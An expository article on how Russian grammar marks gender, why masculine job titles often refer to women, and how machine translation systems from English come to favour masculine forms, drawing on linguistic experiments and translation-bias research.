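# Masculine as the default gender in Russian, and its effect on machine translation

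## What Russian grammar makes a translator decide

Every Russian noun has a grammatical gender, either masculine, feminine or neuter, and other words in the sentence change their form to match. When a noun names a person, these forms often show whether that person is a man or a woman. Russian speakers use the masculine when they don't know the person's gender, have a mixed group in mind, or think gender is irrelevant. This masculine default often extends to women whose gender everyone knows. English marks gender on little besides "he" and "she", so anyone who translates from English into Russian has to add gender that the original lacks. Machine translation systems have to do the same, and they mostly add the masculine.

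The difficulty comes from translating between languages that express gender to different degrees. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, sorts languages by how much gender they express. Turkish and Finnish express almost none outside pairs like "sister" and "brother". English also has gendered pronouns. In languages such as Spanish and Arabic, every noun has a gender and the words around it agree with it, and Russian belongs with these. The survey's example is "He/She is a good friend", which has no gender marking in Turkish and several gender markings in Spanish. Russian is not unusual in this respect. Of the 30 European languages in which *EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) tested language models for gender stereotypes, 20 mark gender on adjectives, nouns or verbs, and English is among the other ten.

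### Which words show gender

A Russian noun's ending usually shows its gender. Стол (stol, "table") ends in a consonant and is masculine, книга (kniga, "book") is feminine, and окно (okno, "window") is neuter. For objects, gender is only a matter of form. When a noun refers to a person, its gender mostly matches the person's, sometimes despite the ending. Папа (papa, "dad") has a feminine ending but takes masculine adjectives and verbs, and задира (zadira, "bully") takes masculine or feminine ones depending on who the bully is. Many job titles stay masculine even when they refer to a woman. Russian speakers do not ordinarily use the neuter for an adult, which leaves a translator to choose between masculine and feminine.

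Agreement means matching adjectives, past-tense verbs and pronouns to the gender of a noun or its referent. "The tired neighbour has come, he is hungry" is Уставший сосед пришёл, он голоден (ustavshiy sosed prishyol, on goloden), and all five Russian words change if the neighbour is a woman.

| Kind of word | Masculine | Feminine | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participle (a verb form used as an adjective) | уставший (ustavshiy) | уставшая (ustavshaya) | tired |
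| Noun | сосед (sosed) | соседка (sosedka) | neighbour |
| Singular past-tense verb | пришёл (prishyol) | пришла (prishla) | came, has come |
| Third-person pronoun | он (on) | она (ona) | he, she |
| Adjective | голоден (goloden) | голодна (golodna) | hungry |

Russian past-tense verbs show gender but not person, which is surprising to an English speaker. They began as participles used with the verb "to be", which has since dropped out, and they still agree in gender as adjectives do. The conditional ("would come") uses the same forms, so it also shows gender.

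Other parts of the grammar show no gender. Verbs in the present and future tenses have the same form for men and women. In сосед приходит (sosed prikhodit) and соседка приходит (sosedka prikhodit), which both mean "the neighbour comes", only the noun differs. Plural adjectives, participles, verbs and pronouns do not mark gender either, so пришли (prishli, "came") can describe any group, although a few nouns keep a separate plural for women, such as соседки (sosedki, "women neighbours"). The pronoun я (ya, "I") and the words for "you" and "we" also have no gender, but a singular past-tense verb used with я still shows the speaker's gender. A man says я спал (ya spal, "I slept") and a woman says я спала (ya spala).

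### What English leaves out

Some short English sentences, set beside their Russian versions, show where the translator has to choose.

| English | With masculine forms | With feminine forms |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor came. | Врач пришёл. (Vrach prishyol.) | Врач пришла. (Vrach prishla.) |
| I bought this. | Я купил это. (Ya kupil eto.) | Я купила это. (Ya kupila eto.) |
| The doctors came. | Врачи пришли. (Vrachi prishli.) | the same |
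| I am buying this. | Я покупаю это. (Ya pokupayu eto.) | the same |

In the first two rows, a translator who uses the past tense must choose a masculine or feminine verb. The English could describe a man or a woman, so either choice adds information that was not in the original. Russian also has different verbs for arriving on foot and arriving by vehicle, so the translator of "came" must make that choice as well. A translator can sometimes avoid the past tense, for instance by writing that the doctor "is already here", but this changes what the sentence says.

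A Russian reader learns from врач пришла that the doctor is a woman. Врач пришёл is weaker evidence that the doctor is a man, because speakers also use the masculine when they do not know the doctor's gender. This default does not extend to a woman saying "I bought this". She says купила (kupila), and a translation that gives her купил (kupil) makes her sound like a man.

The translator also has to keep the chosen gender consistent across the sentence. Rowe and colleagues collected pairs of translations that differed only in gender, and kept a pair only if the two versions differed by at most two letters in one word. This rule excluded more sentences in Slavic languages than in others, probably because Slavic languages often mark gender on several words. A translation prompt in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) asks a model to keep gender consistent across Russian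 verb forms, pronouns and adjective endings, and to preserve the subject's gender if the English implies one, which "The doctor came" does not.

### Gender cues and ambiguous sources

A gender cue is anything in the source text that shows a person's gender: a pronoun, a name, a word like "sister". *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced the first test of gender bias in translation, which uses sentences with such cues. One is "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation". "Her" must refer to the doctor, since English would need "herself" for the nurse. A translator into Russian who has worked this out writes "asked" as the feminine попросила (poprosila), not the masculine попросил (poprosil), although the cue comes several words later in the English.

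A source text is ambiguous when it gives no cue to the gender of a person whose gender the translation may have to show. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, illustrate this with sets of three sentences that differ in a single word. One sentence reads "The mechanic called to inform someone that he had completed the repair", and the other two replace "he" with "she" and "they". Only the versions with "he" and "she" have a single right answer for the mechanic's gender. When the researchers hired professional translators to mark versions of such sentences in Russian and other languages, the instructions counted both genders as correct in the ambiguous cases. The fact that most mechanics are men is not a cue, because it does not establish the gender of the one who called.

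Human translators also have to choose a gender when the source doesn't state one. Daphne du Maurier never states the gender of the cook in her novel *Rebecca*, and Savoldi and colleagues recount that translators into five languages with grammatical gender made the character either a man or a woman. According to *ConGA* (2026), a set of guidelines for annotating gender in translations, a model must likewise "make a choice" when the source gives no cue and the target language has richer gender marking. Both models in its evaluation mostly produced the masculine.

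Whether a source sentence is ambiguous about gender depends on how much of the surrounding text the translator has. "The doctor came" may follow a paragraph about Dr Anna Smith, which indicates that the doctor is a woman, but a program that receives one sentence at a time cannot use that paragraph. The yearly comparison of systems at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has been moving away from single sentences. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that they supplied whole documents of several paragraphs.

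A gender cue can also be lost before the text reaches Russian. Some services have translated between two languages by going through English, a practice known as bridging. In AlgorithmWatch's *Female historians and male nurses do not exist*, a Google spokesperson attributed a French-to-German error to this practice. The Polish sentence "Kupiłam to" ("I bought this") shows that the speaker is a woman. Translating it into English first removes that information, so the source for the Russian translation is ambiguous.

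A masculine form in a Russian translation can be correct, unsupported by the source, or wrong. In врач сказала, что она устала (vrach skazala, chto ona ustala, "the doctor said she was tired"), the masculine noun врач is correct because it is also the ordinary word for a woman doctor. If the English is only "The doctor came", the masculine verb in врач пришёл is a guess, though it may be right. If the English is "The doctor said she was tired", the translation врач сказал, что он устал (vrach skazal, chto on ustal, "the doctor said he was tired") contradicts it.

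### How a translation system produces a sentence

A modern translation system is built around a model, a very large mathematical function, rather than a set of written grammar rules. Developers adjust the model's internal numbers on existing text until it predicts that text well. The most useful text for translation is parallel text, which pairs English sentences with Russian translations made by people.

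The model writes from left to right in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the English source, it assigns a probability to every token that could come first in the Russian. Once the first token is in place it assigns probabilities for the second, given the source and the first token, and so on to the end. The probability of a whole translation *y* of a source *x* is the product of the steps:

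P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

In an example with invented numbers and whole words as tokens, a model translating "The doctor came" might give врач a probability of 0.9 as the first word. After врач, it might give the masculine verb пришёл 0.6 and the feminine пришла 0.3, with the rest going to other verbs. The masculine sentence then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and the feminine one 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. In a longer sentence, the verb also affects everything after it. Once the model has written пришёл, он becomes much more likely than она, so one early ending can set the gender of the whole passage. Sometimes the model commits to a gender even before it writes the noun, as with уставший in the sentence about the neighbour.

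The program still needs a procedure for turning these probabilities into a sentence, and the choice of procedure matters a good deal for gender. The usual one is beam search, which keeps a handful of the most probable partial translations at each step, extends them, and returns the best complete one it has found. In the example it returns врач пришёл every time, and it would do the same if the two verbs had probabilities of 0.46 and 0.44. Even a slight preference for the masculine in the model can thus make the output masculine every time. The alternative is sampling, in which the program draws each token at random according to its probability. Over many draws, the example would yield about two masculine sentences for each feminine one. Staliūnaitė and colleagues draw 128 samples for each source sentence because a single output from beam search cannot show how the model divides its probability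 between the genders.

They also propose that the feminine should be clearly more probable when the source has "she", and that masculine and feminine should be equally probable when the source is ambiguous. In the ambiguous case, they say, a well-designed system should ask the user or offer more than one translation, because settling on a single one "necessarily relies on biases". The proposal for "she" is hard to dispute, but equal probability in ambiguous cases is more open to argument for Russian, since speakers themselves conventionally use the masculine when gender is unknown. Even equal probabilities would not help a user who sees only the result of beam search.

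Two kinds of model are used for translation today. Dedicated translation models only translate, and they learn mainly from parallel text. Many consist of an encoder, which turns the source sentence into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which writes the translation from them. The two models that Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested, OPUS-MT and M2M100, are of this kind. OPUS-MT was trained on freely available parallel text, and M2M100 translates directly between any two of 100 languages. Such a model can miss a gender cue even when it has the whole source sentence. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) found that in encoder-decoder models the word "she" often failed to produce a feminine form when the occupation was stereotypically male.

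The other kind is the general language model, which learns to continue text of every sort and translates because a user asks it to. The English sentence is part of the prompt, the text that the model continues, and the model produces the Russian token by token as before. These models now have a large place in the field. Of the 60 systems that Kocmi and colleagues evaluated in 2025, participants submitted 36, and the organisers collected the output of the other 24 from language models and popular online translators. Developers still build specialised models, and *North Small Translate* (2026) presents a recent one whose developers made translation quality their main aim. Developers can also train a general model further on parallel text, so the two kinds overlap.

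Some recent systems add a stage that selects among several translations. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had language models generate candidate translations one after another, with a prompt that asked for refinements. Language models then compared the candidates in pairs, and the one with the most votes became the output. The candidates for "The doctor came" could well include both the masculine пришёл and the feminine пришла, so the gender in the output can depend on the comparisons as well as on how the candidates were generated.

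### An early complaint

Complaints about masculine output are older than this technology. In 2011 Spanish newspapers interviewed Londa Schiebinger, a historian of science at Stanford University, in Madrid. When she later ran the text through Google Translate, the English repeatedly called her "he", as Schiebinger (2014) reported in *Nature*. Spanish usually omits the subject pronoun, so "dijo" can mean "he said" or "she said", and the system had to add a pronoun in English much as it has to add an ending in Russian. Savoldi and colleagues, who open their survey with this case, add that the text contained several feminine mentions of her. The source therefore indicated her gender, and the translation contradicted it.

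Schiebinger's own explanation was that "he" is more common than "she" on the web. In the summer of 2012 she raised the problem with Google and several language-processing experts at a workshop at Harvard, and after about 20 minutes they answered, "We can fix that!" Four years later, Schiebinger (2016) wrote in *Gendered Innovations* that Google had wanted to fix the problem but couldn't, and that a Stanford laboratory had given up after working on it for a year. Google announced gender-specific translations in December 2018. Until then, according to Johnson (2020) in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*, the service translated the Turkish for "he/she is a doctor" as a sentence about a man, and the Turkish for "he/she is a nurse" as one about a woman.

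## Russian nouns that stay masculine when they refer to a woman

Most Russian job titles, like врач ("doctor"), stay masculine when they refer to a woman. Some also have a feminine counterpart, and these counterparts differ in how they sound to Russian speakers. A translator who uses the masculine noun for a woman may therefore be following normal usage with one job title and making a mistake with another.

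### Kinds of noun

*The Interaction of Morphological and Stereotypical Gender Information in Russian* (Garnham and Yakovlev, 2015) sorts Russian nouns for people into six classes.

| Class | Example | Can the masculine noun refer to a woman? |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine noun with no feminine partner | электрик (elektrik, "electrician") | Yes |
| Masculine noun with a colloquial feminine partner | врач, врачиха (vrachikha, "doctor") | Yes |
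| Pair in ordinary use | учитель (uchitel'), учительница (uchitel'nitsa, "teacher") | Yes, where gender is unimportant |
| Pair with a separate word for each gender | медбрат (medbrat), медсестра (medsestra, "nurse") | No |
| Feminine noun with no masculine partner | няня (nyanya, "nanny") | There is no ordinary masculine noun |
| Common-gender noun | коллега (kollega, "colleague") | One noun serves for both, and agreement follows the person |

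Like врач, профессор (professor) stays masculine when it refers to a woman. Its feminine partner, профессорша (professorsha), is colloquial and once meant a professor's wife. For a study of stereotypes, Garnham and Yakovlev listed 160 job and role names from the first three classes in the table. Only 44 had a feminine partner in ordinary use, while 61 had a colloquial one and 55 had none. The researchers chose these nouns for an experiment, so the counts don't cover Russian vocabulary as a whole, but they suggest how often a translator has no accepted feminine noun to use.

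When a masculine noun has a feminine counterpart in ordinary use, the masculine noun is less specific but can still refer to a woman. The words for "nurse" are an exception. Медбрат cannot refer to a woman because it contains the word for "brother", while медсестра contains the word for "sister". "The nurse" is usually translated as медсестра, which makes the nurse female even if the English doesn't specify a gender.

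Common-gender nouns include задира (zadira, "bully"), сирота (sirota, "orphan") and судья (sud'ya, "judge"). Garnham and Yakovlev give the pair наш новый коллега сказал (nash novyy kollega skazal) and наша новая коллега сказала (nasha novaya kollega skazala). Both mean "our new colleague said", but the first refers to a man and the second to a woman. Новый врач (novyy vrach, "new doctor"), however, may well refer to a woman, so an automatic test that looks only at the adjective could easily misjudge either новый коллега or новый врач.

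Feminine counterparts, where they exist, vary in tone. Slioussar and Antropova (2025), in *Gender stereotypes in agreement processing with role nouns*, call врачиха (vrachikha, "woman doctor") derogatory and say that авторка (avtorka, "woman author") is used mostly by speakers who support feminist values. The University of Warwick's *SMLC Inclusive Language Guides* also list докторша (doktorsha, "woman doctor") and секретарша (sekretarsha, "woman secretary") as disparaging. The suffix -ша can also mean "wife of", as in генеральша (general'sha), a general's wife. Sound can be an obstacle too, as with хирург (khirurg, "surgeon"), whose feminine form would be хируржка (khirurzhka), which is awkward to say.

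A suffix alone does not determine a word's tone. Авторка is contested, but студентка (studentka, "woman student") and журналистка (zhurnalistka, "woman journalist") have the same suffix, -ка, and nobody finds them provocative. Some contested feminine titles, such as адвокатка (advokatka, "woman lawyer") and поэтка (poetka, "woman poet"), first appeared in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, later fell out of use or took on a negative tone, and have come back through feminist writing.

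### Agreement by referent

Speakers also began to show that a professional was a woman by keeping the noun masculine and making the verb feminine. Linguists date the first examples to the 1920s, when women were entering many occupations with masculine names. If the doctor is a woman, a Russian speaker can now say "the doctor came" as either врач пришёл, with a masculine verb that agrees with the noun, or врач пришла, with a feminine verb that agrees with the referent.

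How often people choose the feminine depends on the word that has to agree. In *Gender mismatch in Russian*, Gerasimova asked more than 100 native speakers to fill in the missing endings in sentences whose first half made it clear that the person was a woman. In one, Tanya could not sleep all night, and "our responsible project manager" was preparing a presentation. Gerasimova compared the participants' choices with two older sources, a questionnaire that the linguist Muchnik distributed to 3,780 people in 1963 and a count of newspaper texts from the 1960s and 1970s.

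| Feminine form chosen for a woman | Questionnaire, 1963 | Newspapers, 1960s–70s | Gerasimova's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb: врач пришла | 51.7% | 95.4% | 74.8% |
| Adjective: новая врач (novaya vrach, "new doctor") | 25.0% | 31.0% | 7.9% |
| Possessive: моя врач (moya vrach, "my doctor") | no figure | no figure | 8.8% |

Gerasimova concludes that agreement by referent has become less common over 50 years. For adjectives, both older sources support this. For verbs, they disagree, because the feminine is now less common than it was in the newspapers but more common than it was in the questionnaire. The questionnaire is arguably the better comparison, because it also asked people to choose a form for a woman. Muchnik's younger respondents favoured врач пришла more than the oldest did, which would fit a rise in feminine verbs.

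The most common answer in the new survey, at 68%, combined masculine words before the noun with a feminine verb, as in новый врач пришла (novyy vrach prishla, "the new doctor came"). This is standard Russian. The reverse combination, новая врач пришёл, is ungrammatical because a feminine adjective requires a feminine verb. Adjectives that form part of the job's name stay masculine. A dentist is зубной врач (zubnoy vrach, literally "dental doctor"), and even speakers who would accept новая врач reject зубная врач.

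These preferences follow a pattern that linguists have found in many languages. Corbett (2022), in *The Agreement Hierarchy revisited*, sets out four positions in which a word may agree with a noun:

attributive > predicate > relative pronoun > personal pronoun

Some nouns allow two kinds of agreement, one that follows their form and one that follows their meaning. The hierarchy runs from attributive words (such as "new" in "the new doctor") to the predicate (usually the verb), then to relative pronouns (such as "who") and finally to personal pronouns (such as "she"). For any noun that allows both kinds of agreement, the likelihood of agreement by meaning stays the same or rises at each step.

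English has a weaker version of this pattern with "family", which is singular in form but refers to several people. Speakers always say "this family" rather than "these family", but many British speakers say "the family are coming", and almost anyone might continue with "they". Corbett cites a count covering 26 such nouns in spoken British English, which found plural agreement in 32% of verbs, 58% of relative pronouns and 72% of personal pronouns.

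For врач, the choice is between masculine and feminine instead of singular and plural. Gerasimova's figures for feminine agreement, about 8% for adjectives and 75% for verbs, fit the hierarchy, and Corbett reports that the feminine prevails towards its right-hand end. This is usually explained by distance from the noun. An adjective is in the same phrase as the noun and tends to copy its gender. The verb is further away in the sentence structure, and a pronoun may come several sentences later, when the speaker is thinking more of the woman than of the word врач. The hierarchy describes frequencies, so a masculine adjective, a masculine verb and a later она (ona, "she") can all be used for the same woman. Russian also has a stricter rule, consistent with the hierarchy, that excludes a feminine adjective with a masculine verb, as in новая врач пришёл.

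Models trained on Russian text learn much of how these nouns agree. *Semantic agreement and the agreement hierarchy in large language models of Russian* (2024) tested models that predict hidden words in a sentence. All of them followed the limits on mixing masculine and feminine agreement, and their predictions matched speakers' preferences to varying degrees. The gender bias associated with each noun also affected the predictions.

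Speakers don't find all grammatical forms equally acceptable. Slioussar and Antropova asked 98 native speakers to rate the acceptability of sentences from 1 to 5. The nouns had no established feminine counterpart, and the researchers used stereotype scores to divide them into jobs that Russian speakers associate with women and jobs they associate with men. In the table, врач stands in for the nouns tested.

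| Pattern | Example | Jobs associated with women | Jobs associated with men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both masculine | новый врач пришёл | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Masculine adjective, feminine verb | новый врач пришла | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Both feminine | новая врач пришла | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Feminine adjective, masculine verb | новая врач пришёл | 1.5 | 1.3 |

Slioussar and Antropova see a general preference for the masculine in these ratings. They attribute it to the form of the nouns, which look masculine, so feminine agreement sounds odd even where the grammar allows it. That may be right, but the ratings are hard to compare with Gerasimova's survey, where three answers in four had a feminine verb, because her participants knew that the person was a woman. In the rating study, a typical sentence was "The grey-haired teacher tapped the graduate on the shoulder in a friendly way", with only the endings to indicate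 gender, so a reader could take the all-masculine version to be about a man. The ratings do show that новая врач пришла is rated at most slightly lower than новый врач пришла. The rarity of новая врач in the survey suggests that people accept it more readily than they produce it.

According to *Feminitives in linguistic-cultural consciousness of Russian native and non-native speakers*, the principles of agreement with these nouns are not fully formalised, and both native and non-native speakers have difficulty with them.

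### Why the pattern stops at the nominative

Врач can take feminine agreement in the nominative, the case of the subject, but not in the accusative, the case of the direct object. "I met your new doctor" is Я встретил твоего нового врача (ya vstretil tvoyego novogo vracha), with masculine words for "your" and "new" even if the doctor is a woman. The feminine твою новую врача is ungrammatical.

When врач (vrach, "doctor") refers to a woman, speakers can use feminine words with it in the nominative but generally not in other cases, probably because of its endings. In the nominative singular it has no ending, like feminine nouns such as ночь (noch', "night"), so speakers have a model for using it with feminine words. In the other cases its endings differ from those of ночь. "To the night" is ночи (nochi), but "to the doctor" is врачу (vrachu), with an ending that no feminine noun takes. Magomedova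 and Slioussar (2023), in *Gender variation and gender markedness in Russian nouns*, favour this explanation and mention a more radical proposal by the grammarian Zaliznyak: Russian has two nouns врач, a masculine one with all its cases and a feminine one with hardly any.

The conflict should disappear in the plural, where nouns of all genders share most of their endings. Very few words show gender in the plural, but "both" does, and its feminine form is indeed possible in обеих врачей (obeikh vrachey, "of both doctors"). Speakers sometimes break the rule in the singular too, but such examples are marginal.

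In many sentences, the translator cannot choose the adjective's gender. In a translation of "She thanked the new doctor, Anna Smith", the adjective before врача ("doctor") has to be masculine, even though the name Anna indicates a woman. To use a feminine adjective, the translator would need a different noun or construction.

### Masculine as the unmarked gender

Linguists often call the masculine the unmarked gender of Russian. In a pair of related forms, the unmarked one is more general, and speakers use it unless they have a reason to choose the other. In English, for example, "lion" can include lionesses, but "lioness" refers only to females. Kabilanova (2025), in *Approaches to the Translation of Gender-Related Concepts between English and Russian*, gives the Russian example of лаборант (laborant, "laboratory assistant"), which can refer to a man or a woman, while лаборантка (laborantka)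 refers only to a woman. On this account, the masculine noun does not specify the person's gender, so a reader who concludes that the person is a man is making an assumption.

Not every linguist agrees that the masculine is unmarked. Russian uses the neuter in sentences without a subject, such as Стемнело (stemnelo, "it got dark"), where one would expect the most basic form. Some theories therefore describe feminine nouns as [+feminine, −masculine], masculine nouns as [−feminine, +masculine] and neuter nouns as [−feminine, −masculine]. Other linguists point to frequency. In the part of the Russian National Corpus that researchers have counted, about 47% of nouns are masculine, 34% feminine and 18% neuter.

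Magomedova and Slioussar try to reconcile the two positions. They propose that Russian speakers use the neuter when nothing indicates a gender, and the masculine when signals conflict. They call the masculine a "greedy gender", borrowing the term from programming. Their evidence comes from nouns with diminutive and similar suffixes, where the original noun suggests one gender and the suffix another. Speakers chose the masculine more often than the other genders in these cases.

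For people, the disagreement makes little practical difference, since the neuter is hardly available and the masculine is the default on either view. But markedness is a claim about the grammar. It explains why a speaker who doesn't know the doctor's gender says врач пришёл, with a masculine verb, but finding out what the listener then imagines takes an experiment.

### How readers understand masculine nouns

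Garnham and Yakovlev describe a 1993 experiment by Ursula Doleschal in which Russian speakers mostly took supposedly neutral masculine nouns to mean men. Exceptions included врач (vrach, "doctor") and бухгалтер (bukhgalter, "accountant"), which were interpreted as female more often than male. Doleschal suspected that people were drawing on what they knew about who does these jobs.

Garnham and Yakovlev set out to separate the effect of grammar from the effect of this knowledge. They first had 106 native speakers, 87 of them women, estimate the share of men and women in each of 160 roles, on a scale from 1 (all women) to 11 (all men), with 6 as an even split. Although the questionnaire used masculine plurals throughout, the averages were close to the middle: 6.06 for nouns with an ordinary feminine counterpart, 6.25 for those with a colloquial one and 6.78 for those with none. The differences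 between these groups were not significant. When people think explicitly about an occupation, a masculine plural does not stop them from including women.

The reading experiment measured a less deliberate response. Twenty native speakers read pairs of sentences on a screen while a computer recorded how long they spent on each. One pair began "The beautician is talking on the phone", with a masculine noun and a present-tense verb that does not show gender. The next sentence began with "she" or "he". In another version, both sentences were in the past tense, so the first verb already showed the beautician's gender. The experiment used 72 nouns of this kind, divided equally between jobs with a female, a male and a neutral stereotype.

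In the present tense, readers took about 0.6 seconds longer over the second sentence when it began with "she". There was no such delay in the past tense, presumably because the verb had already indicated the person's gender. The delay was largest for nouns with an ordinary feminine counterpart, smaller for those with a colloquial one, and absent for those with none. After a stereotypically male noun with an ordinary feminine counterpart, readers took an average of 3.7 seconds over the sentence with "she" and 2.6 seconds over the one with "he". Readers seem to draw a conclusion from the word the writer did not use. If учительница was available and the writer chose учитель, the teacher is probably a man. Электрик has no such alternative, so readers can infer less from it.

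Plural nouns gave a similar result. Participants read, for instance, that engineers had been building a model for three hours, and then that "some of the men" or "some of the women" decided to take a break. They accepted the two sentences as a sensible pair in 79.3% of cases with men and 67.6% with women. The gap came mainly from nouns with an ordinary feminine counterpart and a male stereotype, for which participants accepted 90% of the pairs with men and 30% of those with women. For the other nouns with a male stereotype, they accepted pairs with women slightly more often than pairs with men.

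The study had only twenty readers, most of them students and staff at two English universities, and several of the effects were only marginally significant. The 30% figure is based on a few dozen judgements at most, so a general masculine bias is easier to believe than the exact pattern.

Slioussar and Antropova have since run larger experiments in which participants uncovered a sentence one word at a time. In the first, 62 speakers read sentences such as "The paediatrician was worried because of the announcement of the quarantine", with masculine or feminine forms of "was" and "worried". The feminine forms slowed them down, by about 27 milliseconds at the word for "worried", compared with about 106 milliseconds for plainly ungrammatical forms. For jobs associated with men, the delay appeared earlier and was larger. For jobs associated with women, reading times did not differ significantly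 from those for an ordinary feminine noun with feminine agreement.

A second experiment, with 51 speakers, used sentences with an adjective before the noun. For jobs associated with men, speakers took even longer to read a masculine adjective followed by a feminine verb than the ungrammatical reverse. The construction is a century old, so novelty cannot fully explain the slower reading.

Readers who react slowly to a feminine verb may have pictured a man, or the masculine-looking noun may only have led them to expect a masculine ending. Stereotypes affect the delay even though the nouns have the same form whichever sex people associate with the job, which suggests that some of the delay comes from how readers picture the person. Together, the experiments contradict the simple claim that readers find the masculine neutral. How male a noun sounds depends on the occupation, and apparently on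 whether Russian has a feminine word for it.

### The dispute over feminine job titles

Slioussar and Antropova note that speakers do not hear врач пришла as a feminist statement. The ideological argument is about feminine nouns, especially recent ones such as авторка and менеджерка (menedzherka, "woman manager"). *Female Presence in the Russian* reports that people often find new feminine titles artificial, although others of the same type are long established.

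Those who prefer the masculine argue that a title names a job, and that a woman's gender is usually no more relevant to her work than a man's. The masculine is stylistically neutral and suits official contexts, while a feminine title draws unnecessary attention to gender. English has also moved towards neutral titles, replacing "stewardess" with "flight attendant". Feminine titles can also sound less prestigious. The Warwick guide's classic example is Anna Akhmatova, who wanted to be a поэт (poet) and disliked поэтесса (poetessa, "poetess") because to her it suggested a lesser kind of writer. A woman who has qualified as a врач (doctor) may reasonably not want a title that sounds like an insult or a term for a doctor's wife.

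The first argument for feminine titles is that they make women visible. If readers tend to picture men when they see masculine nouns, they overlook women in texts that are supposedly about everyone. Agreement by referent only partly solves this, because it needs a singular subject and a word that shows gender, whereas авторка is feminine in every case and in the plural. Supporters can also reply that a feminine title's disparaging tone reflects attitudes to women at work and may fade with use. Russian already has neutral feminine titles, such as студентка and журналистка.

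Garnham and Yakovlev's results complicate both positions. They undermine the idea that the masculine is simply neutral, but they also suggest that a masculine noun sounds more male when it has an accepted feminine partner. If авторка became an everyday word, автор (avtor, "author") might become a less natural word for a woman. A supporter of feminine titles could accept this, since women would have a word of their own, but it would be a real loss to women who want to keep using the masculine. However, the evidence comes from comparing different nouns, and nobody has followed a single noun while its feminine partner became established.

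Opinion in Russia is largely against the new titles. In a 2021 survey of 164,000 users by Rambler, a Russian search engine, only 11% viewed them positively. Users of one website are not a representative sample of the country, but a 2020 poll found similar attitudes, with 7% positive and 58% negative. In *Gender, Language and Perception*, a thesis on inclusivity in Russian, Komova (2024) argues that a significant part of the population opposes inclusive language although researchers have documented the harm that sexist language does, and that existing ways of measuring such attitudes are inadequate. Her questionnaire therefore covers which roles Russian speakers associate with men and women, and what they think of sexist and non-sexist language.

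Kabilanova studied translations by eight professional translators and interviewed them about their choices. Most viewed gender-sensitive language favourably, but in their own work they kept to widely accepted forms to appear professional, unless a client wanted otherwise. A masculine title in a human translation may therefore reflect caution about the audience more than the translator's own preference.

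### Comparison with other languages

A bias towards male readings also appears in other languages. Slioussar and Antropova review experiments on French, German and Spanish in which masculine plurals made a later mention of women less acceptable, particularly for jobs associated with men. *The Role of Grammatical Gender and Gender Stereotypes in Noun Processing* found signs of a male bias in Greek even when the form of a role noun did not show the person's gender.

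Many Spanish job titles have a masculine and a feminine form, such as "enfermero" and "enfermera" (nurse). Others have one form, and the article shows the gender: "el futbolista" is a male footballer and "la futbolista" a female one. Russian has no articles, so a reader may have to wait for the verb to learn the person's gender. Garnham and Yakovlev report that Spanish readers slowed down at "la futbolista" but then had no trouble with "she" in the next sentence. In their Russian experiment, the clash with the stereotype seemed to persist after a gendered verb, though this effect was marginal. Slioussar and Antropova suggest that the Russian verb is a weaker cue because masculine agreement is also correct for a woman. This explains doubts about a masculine ending better than doubts about a feminine one, because a feminine ending can only refer to a woman.

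The Icelandic word "lögga" ("cop") reverses the pattern of врач. It is a feminine noun, and Corbett notes that it can take feminine or masculine agreement when the officer is a man. Icelandic also distinguishes gender in the plural, so the choice is visible there too, whereas in Russian plurals it almost never is. Nouns whose agreement can follow either form or meaning are fairly common, but Slioussar and Antropova consider Russian unusual because practically any masculine job title can take feminine agreement, within the limits described above.

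Feminine titles are more accepted in Ukrainian than in Russian, although the two languages have similar grammar and share many words. Професорка (profesorka, "woman professor") is in regular use. The official spelling rules of 2019 describe how to form such nouns with suffixes like -ка and give авторка as an example, so a word that marks a Russian speaker as a feminist is standard in Ukrainian. Професорка also declines like any other feminine noun, so a Ukrainian translator can show that the professor is a woman even in the grammatical cases where Russian профессор permits only masculine agreement.

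## How a translation system comes to choose the masculine form

A translation system learns Russian from text that people wrote, so the masculine default in their writing carries over into its output. The proportion of masculine forms usually changes along the way. Text can use masculine words far more often than it refers to men, and the finished translations can contain a higher share of masculine forms than the model's probabilities imply. Researchers have studied most of these steps in Italian, Spanish, French or German, and only a few in Russian.

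### What the training text contains

Russian text can mention women as often as men and still refer to most of them with masculine nouns. Suppose a collection of text mentions male and female doctors 500 times each. Writers use the masculine noun врач (vrach, "doctor") for all 500 mentions of men and 475 of the mentions of women. For the other 25, they use a feminine noun such as врачиха (vrachikha). The collection then contains 975 masculine nouns and 25 feminine ones.

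Feminine past-tense verbs would identify some of the doctors as women. Suppose every doctor in the example is the subject of a past-tense verb, and writers choose the feminine form for three quarters of the women they call врач, roughly as native speakers did when asked to fill in missing endings.

| Invented example | Masculine | Feminine |
|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 500 |
| Nouns | 975 | 25 |
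| Past-tense verbs | 619 | 381 |

The verbs show the doctors' gender much better than the nouns do, but they still miss 119 women, whose sentences look the same as sentences about men. After врач, 619 of the 975 verbs (63%) are masculine. Real text would show gender less often, since many sentences have a present-tense verb or use врач as an object.

Women also appear less often than men in real training text. *Improving Gender Translation Accuracy with Filtered Self-Training* (Choubey, Currey and colleagues, 2021) examined 1.6 million pairs of English and Russian sentences. It classed a sentence as masculine if the English had a masculine pronoun and no feminine pronoun or other feminine word, such as "sister", and used the reverse rule for feminine sentences. By this count, 2.4% of the sentences were masculine, 0.5% were feminine, and the rest were not specific to either gender.

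This is direct evidence about Russian training data, but it comes from the English half of each pair. It measures how often the text mentions men and women, not how often the Russian endings are masculine or feminine. Together, the two imbalances would make masculine forms even more common. If the invented example had five men for every woman and writers kept the same habits, 87% of the verbs and more than 99% of the nouns would be masculine.

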